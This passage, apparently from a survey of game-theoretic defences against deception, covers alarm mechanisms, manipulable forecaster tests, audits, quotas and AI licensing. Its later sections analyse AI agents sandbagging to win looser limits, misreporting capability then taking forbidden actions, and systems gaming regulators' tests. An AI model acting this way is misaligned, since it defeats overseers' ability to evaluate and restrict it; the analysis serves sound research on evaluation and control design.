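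No combination of settings was best against all three senders, and the receiver cannot easily choose a good compromise. It can estimate the rate of false alarms by simulating the types on its list, but without a model of a deceiver, it cannot estimate how many deceivers it would miss.

The mechanism also assumes that only an opponent of unexpected depth can cause a mismatch. The defender may instead have misjudged how a simple opponent behaves, or the opponent may be noisier than expected. A DoM(2) defender would even raise the alarm against a DoM(−1) opponent, because a strict hierarchy lists only DoM(1) types. Alon and colleagues suggest listing all the shallower types and replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence.

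They also suggest that these false alarms could explain paranoia, which their earlier account attributed to reasoning too deeply about other people's motives. A person with an oversensitive alarm could become just as suspicious without deep reasoning, because ordinary behaviour would keep looking abnormal.

### A deceiver protected from a deeper one

Alon and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a zero-sum game, where it protected a player that was itself a deceiver. The game has the same payoffs as the third game in the earlier discussion of concavification. The column player pays the row player the amount shown.

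| Row player's action | Table A: Left, Middle, Right | Table B: Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

The rules are as before, except that the game lasts 12 rounds, the row player may not know which table is in use, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end.

A simple row player that knows the table expects the column player to choose at random. In table A, Top is then worth 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so the row player chooses Top. A DoM(0) column player can infer the table from that choice and reply with Middle, which leaves both players with 0. A DoM(1) row player exploits that inference by playing Bottom in table A. The column player then concludes that the table is B, chooses Left and loses 4 points. In the simulations, the gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points.

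A DoM(2) column player recognises the deception and chooses Right, so a row player that plays Bottom in table A loses 2. The DoM(1) row player cannot represent such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choices to noise and keeps losing.

With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that its opponent's choices are not typical of a DoM(0) column player. It has to rely on the typicality test because it cannot see its rewards during the game. The column player's expected behaviour is close to deterministic, so the test that counts frequencies is enough. The row player then switches to the action with the best worst case. In table A this is Top, which guarantees at least 0, whereas Bottom can lose 2. The column player responds with Middle, and both get 0.

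The switch stops the losses, but a row player that knows the table could have done better with the partly revealing strategy described earlier. That strategy guarantees at least 1 per round, averaged over the two tables, against a column player of any depth. The fallback in the simulation earns less because it is chosen for the worst case one round at a time, and always playing Top in table A reveals the table. A defender that can compute the safe strategy for the whole game therefore does better using it from the start than waiting for an alarm.

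### Deceptions that leave no anomaly

The ℵ-mechanism is more useful when the defender cannot compute a safe strategy or when, as in the ultimatum game, the safe strategies guarantee too little. Alon and colleagues present it as an alternative that takes less computation than reasoning one level deeper, which could set off an arms race. They also suggest a similar monitor for language models, which would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context. Combined with a punishment such as blocking users, it might deter people from using models to manipulate others. They did not test the monitor, which would need a reliable account of normal output.

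The mechanism cannot detect a deceiver whose behaviour exactly fits one of the listed types, and such a deceiver can still profit. In the security game from the previous section, the attacker doubled his earnings by acting as though he valued both targets equally. The defender's losses matched what it would expect from an attacker who really valued them equally, so neither test would have detected him. The argument that a deceiver must eventually depart from the behaviour it copies therefore does not hold in every game.

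The mechanism also cannot prevent a single large theft at the end, a danger that remained in the security games too. Alon and colleagues compare such a betrayal to that of the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who feeds the children before she turns on them. In the ultimatum game, a late betrayal gains little because a single round is worth only 1.

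## Behavioural tests that the deceiver knows in advance

The sender that could simulate the ℵ-mechanism learned to pass its tests, though doing so cut its profit. Economists have studied a harder case, in which the deceiver loses nothing by passing the test. Every day, a forecaster announces the probability of rain. She may be an expert who knows the true probabilities, or she may know nothing about the weather and only want to look like an expert. The defender publishes a test in advance, compares her forecasts with the weather, and passes or fails her.

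The best-known test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. An expert passes this test in the long run. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an ignorant forecaster can pass it too, whatever the weather.

She has to randomise, because if her forecasts were predictable, it might rain on exactly the days when she forecast less than 50%. To do this, she only needs to record how often it rained after each forecast. Suppose she forecasts in steps of 10%. It has rained on 23 of the 50 days for which she forecast 40%, which is 3 too many, and on 28 of the 60 days for which she forecast 50%, which is 2 too few. She now forecasts 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5. Rain would make the first record worse and the second better, a dry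 day would do the opposite, and at these odds the two effects nearly cancel on average. Unless one of her records is exactly right, she can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, because a forecast of 0% can never have too little rain and a forecast of 100% can never have too much.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, consider an adversary that sees everything except the forecaster's random draws. Even against this adversary, known strategies reduce calibration error at a rate of about 1/√*T* over *T* days. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

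Calibration therefore reveals little about what a forecaster knows. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, separates them, giving 0 to the first and 0.25 to the second. But if each day's weather were a fair coin toss, an expert would also say 50% every day and score 0.25, so a defender who required a better score would reject the expert.

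### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test ends after *n* days, and an expert who knows the true probabilities passes it with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability at least 1 − *ε* on every possible sequence of weather, by randomising their forecasts in a suitable way.

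The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game. The ignorant forecaster chooses a forecasting plan, and Nature chooses a sequence of *n* wet and dry days. The forecaster's payoff is 1 if she passes the test and 0 if she fails.

Suppose first that Nature has to announce the odds with which it will choose each sequence. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain on each day, given the weather so far, and announce it. She is now an expert on this weather, so she passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*. By the minimax theorem, she can do just as well if she has to fix her own odds first and Nature responds. Some random mixture of forecasting plans therefore passes with probability at least 1 − *ε* against every sequence. (Von Neumann's version of the theorem is enough here, because a plan matters only through which of the 2ⁿ sequences it would pass on, and there are finitely many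 such combinations. Sandroni used a more general version that Ky Fan published in 1953.)

In a zero-sum game against a deceiver, the minimax theorem guarantees the defender a certain chance of success whatever the deceiver does. But when the defender has committed to a test that passes every kind of expert, the theorem instead guarantees the deceiver a good chance of passing. Drawing the test at random from a published list does not help, because the same proof applies to the deceiver's average chance of passing. Lehrer shows in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that a forecaster can even pass every calibration test that a computer could run, all at once, although no computer could carry out the forecaster's strategy.

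*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an especially simple exploit. The defender writes down a benchmark probability for every possible history of the weather, and the forecaster passes if she gave the actual history a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the forecast covers 10 days of rain or no rain, and the benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible histories a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one history at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/1,023. She fails only if the weather follows the history she ruled out, and because she picked it at random, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Her forecast for rain on the first day is either 49.95% or 50.05%, so she passes while giving almost no information about the weather.

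### Longer tests and narrower theories

A defender who sets no deadline for the verdict can sometimes avoid Sandroni's result. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) reports that Dekel and Feinberg found a test that ignorant forecasters cannot manipulate. The forecaster must tell the defender on the first day what she would forecast after every possible history, and the verdict may depend on infinitely many days.

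The defender needs both an infinite test and a forecaster who has to submit a complete theory. Pomatto reports that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any finite test that passes every expert, even if she has to submit a complete theory. Shmaya proved in 2008 that if she gives only daily forecasts, she can also manipulate any infinite test that passes every expert, provided the test is a Borel function. Practically any test one could write down meets that condition.

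Infinite tests also have little practical use. Fortnow and Vohra (2006) observe in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* that some need an unlimited number of steps, while others rely on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis, an unprovable statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

The defender may do better by giving up the promise to pass every expert. Suppose it knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, but not what it is. It asks the forecaster to name the chance in advance, waits 10,000 days, and passes her if the actual frequency is within one percentage point of her answer. An expert passes at least about 95% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can name a number at random, but however she randomises, there is some true chance of rain for which she passes less than 10% of the time. Unlike in the calibration test, she can't adjust her answer as the records come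 in.

Pomatto shows that such a restriction makes testing possible exactly when some weighted average of the theories it allows gives predictions that differ sharply from those of every allowed theory. An observer who knew the restriction but not the true probabilities could predict using this average. The defender can then use a test that passes a forecaster only if the forecaster gave the actual history a higher probability than this observer did. Pomatto proves that tests of this form are the hardest to manipulate for a given length and a given risk of failing an expert.

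This solution has two weaknesses. An expert whose true theory is outside the defender's list fails automatically. It also works only if failing leaves the forecaster worse off than not taking the test, because otherwise an ignorant forecaster would take it and hope to be lucky.

### Comparing forecasters

A second forecaster can supply the standard of comparison. Feinberg and Stewart propose a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the combination of forecasts made and compares each forecast with the actual frequency in that group. Suppose one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same days. The frequency of rain on those days cannot be both 40% and 30%, so if the forecasters disagree this way often enough, at least one will fail. In the formal version, forecasters name intervals of equal width instead of exact numbers.

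An expert passes this test with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. If an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails with probability 1, except when the true probabilities belong to a topologically small set. Feinberg and Stewart use this notion of size because there is no natural way to say how likely each set of true probabilities is.

In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a simpler test. The defender multiplies the probabilities each of two forecasters gave to what happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether the chance of rain that day is 90% or 10%. The expert sees the coin and forecasts that chance, while her rival, who doesn't see it, says 50% every day. If the more likely weather occurs on 18 days out of 20, the expert's product is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², which is about 1,600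 times her rival's 0.5²⁰.

The example also shows why comparing forecasters avoids Sandroni's theorem. If the ignorant forecaster were alone, nobody could fault her, because 50% is the correct chance of rain for anyone who can't see the coin. Sandroni's proof merges Nature's random choice among theories into a single theory that the forecaster can announce. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this fails when another forecaster knows which theory Nature chose. Their test needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and reaches any desired reliability within a fixed time. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless her forecasts are close to the truth on all but a fixed number of days.

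The defender still needs an honest expert. If all the forecasters are ignorant, the comparison of products selects one of them anyway. A strict version of Feinberg and Stewart's test normally fails all but one of the ignorant forecasters, but it can fail experts too. Suppose the true chance of rain is always slightly below 10% and rises towards it. An expert correctly names the interval below 10%, but the long-run frequency is exactly 10%, which belongs to the next interval. The strict test also depends on the ignorant forecasters randomising independently. If they can coordinate their random draws, they can act as a single forecaster and pass together.

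### Tests that are hard to compute

Sandroni's theorem shows that a successful strategy exists, but the forecaster may be unable to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra prove that for any limit on the forecaster's computing time, there is a test that every ignorant forecaster within the limit eventually fails for some kind of weather. But this test takes longer to run than the forecasters that fail it, so it suits a defender with more computing power than the deceiver.

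Their second test is quick to run. It treats wet and dry days as 1s and 0s, which can spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. If they do, the defender checks what probability the forecaster's predictions gave to those factors once the number was known, and fails her if it was below a small threshold *ε*. She passes in every other case.

An expert is safe, because she fails only if something happens whose true probability was below *ε*. To be safe in all possible weather, an ignorant forecaster has to give the right factors of every number a probability of at least *ε*. She could then factor any number in about 1/*ε* attempts by drawing random sequences from her own forecasts. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method of factoring exists, and much of cryptography relies on there being none. A third test by Fortnow and Vohra replaces factoring with a harder class of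 problems, those that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

These tests protect the defender only when the outcomes happen to pose hard problems. Real weather almost never encodes a factoring problem, so nearly everyone would pass the factoring test. Limiting the deceiver's computing power does not make ordinary calibration tests safe either. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found an efficient way to manipulate each of them. A more capable deceiver is also more likely to be able to solve the hard problems.

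### Contracts and regulation by bets

With a pass-or-fail test, the forecaster cares only about her chance of passing. A contract can instead vary her gain or loss with what she says and what happens. Suppose the defender knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is either below 25% or above 75%, and offers the forecaster a bet. She names "rain" or "dry", receives 1 if she is right and pays 2 if she is wrong. An expert is right more than 75% of the time, so she expects to gain more than 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An ignorant forecaster who tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average, so she declines the bet.

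Pomatto shows that no pass-or-fail test works if this is all the defender knows. An ignorant forecaster can pass about half the time just by tossing a coin to pick one half of the range.

The bet works because probabilities in the middle of the range are ruled out. If a 50% chance of rain were also possible, the contract would have to be profitable for an expert who knew that the chance was 50%. It would then be equally profitable for an ignorant forecaster who considered rain and dry weather equally likely. Babaioff and co-authors, whose result Pomatto reports, prove that a contract can separate experts from ignorant forecasters only if the set of possible probabilities is not convex, meaning that it leaves out some mixture of its members.

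*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a regulator that can observe what an AI system does but not how it works. A company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a published menu. The licence determines how much the company may earn, up to a cap, based on the system's test results. The regulator wants every compliant company, and no non-compliant one, to find a licence that is profitable on average, so that non-compliant companies choose to stay out.

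Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the probability distributions of the non-compliant systems' test results form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Convexity here means that randomly switching between two non-compliant systems never produces a compliant one.

Many reasonable standards fail this condition. Suppose a standard requires a system to be more than 75% accurate for each of two equal-sized groups of users, and a company has two systems, neither of which complies.

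| System | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95% | 65% | No |
| H | 65% | 95% | No |
| Random choice between G and H | 80% | 80% | Yes |

On average, any licence pays the random mixture halfway between what it pays G and H. If the mixture earns more than the fee, then at least one of G and H does too, so the regulator can't admit the mixture while keeping both of them out. An honest company with a single system that is 80% accurate for both groups produces the same results as the mixture, so the regulator can't admit that company without also admitting G or H.

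Most checklists have the same problem, because a system is non-compliant if it fails any one item, and the set of such systems is rarely convex. The regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant, but this excludes some honest companies. It can instead switch to a standard that meets the convexity condition, such as average accuracy. But G and the honest company's system both average 80%, so this standard would not protect each group.

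In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company exploits a careless regulator. The regulator bans three distributions over three possible results, with probabilities of (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A company that mixes them equally gets each result a third of the time. If the regulator compares the evidence only with each banned distribution separately, the company gets a profitable licence. With 1,000 results split evenly, those results are about 13 times more likely under the mixture than under any one of the banned distributions. A regulator that also bans the mixtures keeps the company out.

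When a standard can be enforced, the licence can be a series of bets. Suppose the standard is accuracy above 80%. The licence is initially worth the fee, and the company chooses how much of it to stake on each answer. At one possible stake, every correct answer multiplies the licence's value by 1.1 and every wrong answer multiplies it by 0.6. A system that is exactly 80% accurate breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. With 90 correct answers out of 100, the licence grows to about 32 times the fee, or to the cap if that is lower. With 70 correct answers, it becomes almost worthless. A system that is less than 80% accurate cannot make a profit on average, whatever the company stakes.

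Singh and colleagues also tried licences on systems that classify pictures of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary system learned to rely on the background. A second system, trained to do well on the group of pictures it classified worst, relied on the background less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second system's licence reached the cap, while the first system couldn't recover its fee.

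These guarantees assume that companies respond rationally to expected profit, because the mechanism does not physically prevent anyone from deploying a system. They also assume that the test results are representative. A system that could recognise the regulator's questions and answer only those well would wrongly receive a licence.

### Quotas on claims

Some tests work even when the agent knows them completely. Suppose an agent asks the defender for help with 100 decisions. In each, its need is high with probability one half, independently of the others. The agent gains 3 from help when its need is high and 1 when it is low, and the defender loses 2 by helping. Helping therefore raises their combined payoff only when the need is high. But if the defender considers each request separately, the agent will claim high need every time.

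*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this problem with a quota. The agent must claim high need in exactly 50 of the 100 decisions, and the defender helps in those 50. Lying can no longer get the agent more help, only move help from one decision to another. Moving it from a high-need decision to a low-need one lowers the agent's payoff by 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent does best to be as honest as the quota allows, and the defender never has to check a claim.

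The quota forces a few lies. If the agent's need is high in 55 of 100 decisions, it has to understate its need in 5 of them, and if its need is high in 45, it has to exaggerate in 5. On average, it misreports about 4 decisions in 100. The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* decisions, so with 10,000 decisions the average is about 40, or 0.4%. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original definition of approximate honesty but confirmed that the theorem holds and that the share of lies still approaches zero as *K* grows.

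Like the calibration test, the quota checks only frequencies. The ignorant forecaster could exploit this because she didn't care which days received which forecasts, as long as she passed. A quota works when the agent cares which decisions its claims affect. The seller from the first section cares only about money. If he had to call exactly half of 100 items good, and the buyer accepted them all, he would collect 50 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 600 however he labelled them, so he would no longer gain by lying but wouldn't gain by being honest either.

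The general theorem covers any number of agents and any finite set of options, and it requires no payments. In one example, two people vote repeatedly between two options, and each person's preference may be weak or strong in either direction. In a single vote, everyone would claim a strong preference. With a quota, each person must report each of the four preferences in a quarter of the votes, so they save their strong claims for the votes they care about most.

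The target must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one agent better off on average without making another worse off. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that average payoffs then approach the target in every equilibrium, so the quota avoids the bad equilibria that the revelation principle does not rule out. An agent that is as honest as the quota allows can also secure nearly its target payoff, whatever the others do. With three or more agents, the mechanism must also guard against collusion by replacing suspiciously correlated reports with random ones.

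A quota can also recover gains that a mediator would lose by handling each trade separately. In another of their examples, a buyer and a seller each have five equally likely values for an object. No incentive-compatible mechanism that both are willing to join can produce every worthwhile trade. If they bargain over many objects at once and each must report each value for a fifth of the objects, the share of wrong decisions falls towards zero.

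All this depends on the defender knowing how often each level of need occurs. If the agent's need is high 70% of the time, a quota of 50 in 100 decisions leaves it without help in about 20 decisions where help would be worthwhile. If the true rate is 30%, the defender provides help in about 20 decisions where it isn't worthwhile. A defender that set the quota from the agent's past claims would give the agent a reason to exaggerate early, much as attackers in security games profited by pretending to have other preferences.

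When decisions come one after another, the agent also has to be patient. An agent that cares much more about today than tomorrow may use up its claims too early. Towards the end, the quota may force its remaining claims, so the defender can no longer learn anything from them.

The decisions must also be independent of one another. If a crisis can make all the needs high at once, the law of large numbers no longer keeps the count of high needs close to 50. An agent with 100 high needs would have to report half of them as low, and the defender could not tell the crisis from an ordinary year.

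## Audits, evidence and penalties

A quota limits lying without requiring the defender to check any particular claim. A defender that can check claims can audit them instead, and it doesn't need to audit them all. In the seller's market, the buyer pays 10 for an item the seller calls good and 2 for one the seller calls bad, so lying about a bad item earns the seller an extra 8. Suppose the buyer commits to auditing a share *a* of the items described as good. If an audit exposes a lie, the seller gets only 2 for the item and pays a fine *F*.

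A lie then earns 10 with probability 1 − *a* and 2 − *F* with probability *a*, while honesty about a bad item earns 2. Honesty is at least as profitable if:

*a* ≥ 8/(8 + *F*)

With a fine of 32, the buyer has to audit 20% of the items described as good. As in the D-Day game, it can publish this rate but has to hide which items it will audit.

An audit may fail to expose a skilled liar. If an audit exposes a lie only with probability *d*, the product *a* × *d* must be at least 8/(8 + *F*).

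| Fine | Audit rate needed if *d* = 1 | If *d* = 0.5 | If *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 32 | 20% | 40% | No rate is enough |
| 72 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 792 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

At a fine of 32, the buyer has to audit every item when *d* is 0.2. If *d* is lower, no audit rate deters the seller. A liar with several possible lies will prefer the one auditors are worst at detecting, so the buyer should use the value of *d* for that lie rather than an average. The required audit rate also rises with the gain from lying. Even with perfect audits, a fine of 32 would deter a lie that could bring in an extra 800 only if the buyer audited at least 96% of such claims.

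An audit may also wrongly condemn a good item, with probability *e*. At the lowest audit rate that deters lying, the honest seller of a good item then loses 8*e*/*d* on average, whatever the fine. With *e* = 5%, that is 0.4 per item if detection is perfect (*d* = 1), but 2 if *d* = 0.2. If auditors condemn honest sellers as often as liars (*e* = *d*), the average loss is 8, and the seller would do equally well selling good items to the dealer who pays 2.

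### What the liar has to lose

Since audits cost money, a buyer would rather raise the fine than the audit rate. Suppose each audit costs 5 and the buyer gains 2 on each good item it buys for 10. If it audited every item, it would lose 3 on each good one. With a fine of 32, it audits one in five, which costs an average of 1 per good item and leaves a gain of 1.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, applied this reasoning to law enforcement. Spending on police and courts helps determine the probability of catching and convicting an offender, and the public also chooses the size and form of the punishment. Catching offenders is expensive, so the best policy usually leaves some crime. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker's optimal amount of crime minimises society's total loss, including the cost of enforcement. The seller's market has a sharp cut-off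 only because every lie is worth the same amount, 8. If some lies were worth much more than others, the buyer might do better to tolerate the few that were too expensive to deter.

A fine can reduce the need for audits only up to the amount the liar can be made to lose. The formula omits this limit, so it implies that an enormous fine would make audits almost unnecessary. A seller with only 32 will treat a fine of 792 as a fine of 32, and a buyer who relies on the larger figure will audit far too little.

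The buyer can ease this limit by rewarding honesty. Robert Townsend began the economic study of costly verification in 1979, with models in which a principal can check a single agent's private information at a cost. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png added in 1989 that a tax authority does best, in very general circumstances, to audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true.

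In the seller's market, the buyer could pay only 2 for an unaudited item described as good, and 42 for one that passes an audit. At an audit rate of 20%, a good item still brings in 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42 = 10 on average. A bad item brings in 2 whatever the seller calls it, so the buyer needs no fine. However, the seller has to accept the risk of getting only 2 for a good item, and the audits have to be perfect, because a liar who passed one would collect 42. If audits expose only half of all lies, the buyer also needs a fine of 40, compared with 72 at the same audit rate with the ordinary prices.

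### Checking claims without fines

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a defender that can neither fine anyone nor pay for honesty. In one example, a dean has one job to give to one of several departments. Each department wants the job, and only that department knows how much the dean would gain by giving it the job. The dean can check a claim at a cost, but can punish a liar only by withholding the job.

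The dean does best to name a favoured department and a threshold. Suppose the departments are history and physics, the job's value in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If history is favoured, it gets the job without a check unless physics claims a value above 40. If physics claims more than 40, the dean checks the department with the higher claim and gives it the job if the claim is true.

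The threshold is the value at which the dean does equally well on average with or without a check. If physics is worth exactly 40, giving the job to history unchecked brings the dean 50 on average. Checking to find the better department brings 58 on average, minus 8 for the check, which is also 50. Averaged over all possible values, this mechanism brings the dean 60.8, compared with 58.7 for always checking the higher claim and 50 for never checking.

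Neither department can gain by lying. If physics claims 40 or less, history gets the job whatever history reports, and otherwise history can win only with a claim that passes a check. A physics department worth less than 40 could win only with a false claim, which the check would expose. This is true whatever the other department reports, so a department gains nothing by modelling its rival more deeply. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, prove that in this setting, requiring honesty to be best against every possible set of reports, rather than only on average, does not reduce what the defender can achieve.

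If the dean can also impose a limited fine, the probability of a check falls from 1 to 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the fine as a multiple of what the job is worth to the department. This is the formula from the seller's market with *f* = *F*/8. A fine of three times the job's value reduces the probability to 1/4, and because the dean checks less often, the threshold falls from 40 to 20. The dean therefore relies less on the default and more on what the departments report. The calculation assumes that the job is worth the same to a department whatever its type.

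All else equal, the dean should favour the department that is most expensive to check, so every department has a reason to make itself harder to check, and a capable deceiver could do so. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a defender may have to change the mechanism where agents can affect the cost of checking. They also assume that a check reveals the truth. Their result holds approximately if checks are nearly perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the dean can only pick the department with the best average. They do not resolve the cases in between.

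Other researchers have varied the penalty and the number of audits. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a defender that learns the truth only after awarding the prize and can take back only part of its value. With many agents, the defender should shortlist everyone who claims a value above a threshold, along with a fraction of those below it, and then choose a winner from the shortlist at random. Including some weak candidates gives them a reason to be honest. If the penalty takes away three-quarters of the prize's value, a successful liar keeps a quarter, so an honest weak candidate needs at least a quarter of a liar's chance of winning. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) covers a defender that can audit only some of the agents who want a share of a divisible good.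 That defender does best to combine random audits of selected agents with deliberate changes to the amounts it hands out.

### Evidence that an agent can hide but not forge

Some claims need no audit, because a liar could not produce the evidence for them. Suppose a laboratory certifies good items free of charge and never certifies a bad one. If the buyer pays 10 for an item with a certificate and 2 for one without, the seller will show every certificate it has and can't pass off a bad item as good.

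Economists use the term "hard evidence" for evidence that an agent can withhold but cannot forge. In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont worked out how to design mechanisms when each type of agent can make only some of the possible claims. A certificate proves that an item is good, but its absence doesn't prove that the item is bad, because the seller could have hidden the certificate. This does no harm while the seller wants its goods to look as good as possible, but it becomes a problem when an agent gains by looking worse than it is.

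*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026, marked as preliminary) models an AI agent whose type is unknown to the designer. The type consists of the agent's preferences and its capabilities, including both the actions it can take and how much it can find out about the world. A more capable agent can imitate a less capable one by failing tests on purpose, but a less capable agent cannot pass tests that are beyond it. The paper builds its theory around this asymmetry, which lets the designer infer from a good score that the agent has at least that much ability, but infer little from a bad one.

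In this theory, a report can be any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, such as a test score, a record from a trial period or conduct during training. An agent may misreport because it understands what the score is for. Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can also produce misreporting without any such understanding. Developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, while systems whose misconduct goes undetected survive.

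The revelation principle still holds if any agent that can pass as a middling type can also pass as every weaker type the middling type could imitate. The principle now covers obedience to the mechanism's recommendations as well as honest reporting.

### Lying and then disobeying

The mechanisms described so far determine the outcome after receiving the reports. In this setting, the agent also acts after reporting, often with new information. A good mechanism must therefore prevent double deviations, in which the agent misreports its type and then disobeys the recommendation it receives.

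Suppose a weak agent can do only routine work, while a strong one can also do something dangerous. The designer forbids the dangerous action to agents that report being strong, but not to those that report being weak, since weak agents can't do it anyway. A strong agent gets a payoff of 5 if it reports honestly and obeys. If it claims to be weak and then does only routine work, it gets 4, so it doesn't benefit from lying alone. If it reports honestly, it can't disobey, because the dangerous action is forbidden. But if it claims to be weak and then takes the dangerous action, it gets 10. The designer can prevent this by forbidding each agent everything beyond its reported ability, and an honest weak agent loses nothing under this rule.

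The designer can attach rewards to reports and actions, and Bergemann and colleagues find two conditions that together determine which behaviour such rewards can produce. One condition concerns obedience. Suppose the designer wants an agent to stop when it sees a red light and go when it sees a green one. Only the agent can see the light, so the designer can reward only the action.

| What the agent sees | Agent's own payoff from stopping | Agent's own payoff from going | Reward for stopping that produces the right action |
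|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 5 | At least 4 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | At most 3 |

No reward meets both requirements, because the agent's two payoffs total 1 + 3 = 4 if it does as the designer wants and 5 + 0 = 5 if it does the reverse. Obedience is possible only if swapping the actions meant for any two of the agent's signals would not raise its total payoff. With more than two signals, the same must hold for longer cycles, in which each signal gets the action meant for the next.

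The other condition applies the same reasoning to honesty, with types in place of signals and whole deals in place of actions. A deal is the set of rewards and permissions that follows a report. An agent values a deal by what it would get from its best available action, whether or not that action is obedient. Suppose type A values its own deal at 5 and B's at 7, while type B values its own at 6 and A's at 8. If each can pass as the other, no bonus can keep both honest, because B needs at least 2 extra to report truthfully and A would then want B's deal even more. If B can pass as A but A can't pass as B, a bonus of 2 for reporting B is enough. One-sided imitation makes the designer's task easier because it breaks the cycle in which each type wants the other's deal. Agents with the same abilities but different preferences can still imitate each other in both directions.

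### When capable agents pretend to be weak

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming to appear less capable. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In the paper's worked example, the designer can't pay bonuses and can only use the agent's test score to set a cap on the agent's actions, such as a spending limit.

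Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the agent sees this amount. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and what the agent spends. An agent with a bias of 0.25 always wants to spend 0.25 too much, so if it can spend any amount, the loss is 0.25² = 0.0625.

A cap of 0.75, the best for this agent, reduces the expected loss to about 0.042. When the right amount is below 0.5, the agent still overspends by 0.25. When it is above 0.5, the agent spends 0.75, which is wrong by at most 0.25 and often by much less. More biased agents should get tighter caps, and the best cap for an agent with bias *b* is 1 − *b*, or the most the agent can spend if that is lower.

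The designer would therefore like to give each agent the cap that suits its bias. Whether a test can help depends on how bias varies with ability. Suppose there are two equally likely agents, a weak one that can spend at most 0.9 and a strong one that can spend up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.5, so their ideal caps are 0.9 and 0.5. The table gives the designer's average loss.

| | Designer knows each agent's type | Best caps based on test scores | Best single cap |
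|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent is more biased | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Strong agent is less biased | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.057 |

If the strong agent is less biased, its ideal cap is the looser one, so it has no reason to fail the test. The weak agent can't pass, so the designer does as well as if it knew both types. If the strong agent is more biased, the looser cap is meant for the weak agent, and the strong agent deliberately fails the test to get it. A designer that set the ideal caps and trusted the scores would lose 0.075 on average. Its best option is to give both agents the same cap of about 0.64, which makes the test useless.

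Bergemann and colleagues prove the same pattern for a continuous range of abilities. Agents report honestly only if the cap never falls as the score rises. When bias falls with ability, the ideal caps already meet this requirement, so the designer can use evaluation to get the full-information payoff. When bias rises with ability, the designer does no better with evaluation than with one cap for everyone. If bias first rises and then falls, the designer should give agents of intermediate ability the same cap and the most capable agents a higher one, because a very high score is then evidence of low bias as well as high ability.

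The example makes the strong assumption that bias depends only on ability and that the designer knows how. If the designer in the two-agent case wrongly believed that the strong agent was the less biased one, it would give the strong agent a cap of 0.9 and the weak one 0.5. Its average loss would be about 0.094, much worse than with a single cap. The example also assumes that the designer can commit to its caps, that the agent sees the right amount perfectly and never wants to spend too little, and that permissions take the form of an upper limit. More complicated sets of permissions can sometimes do slightly better.

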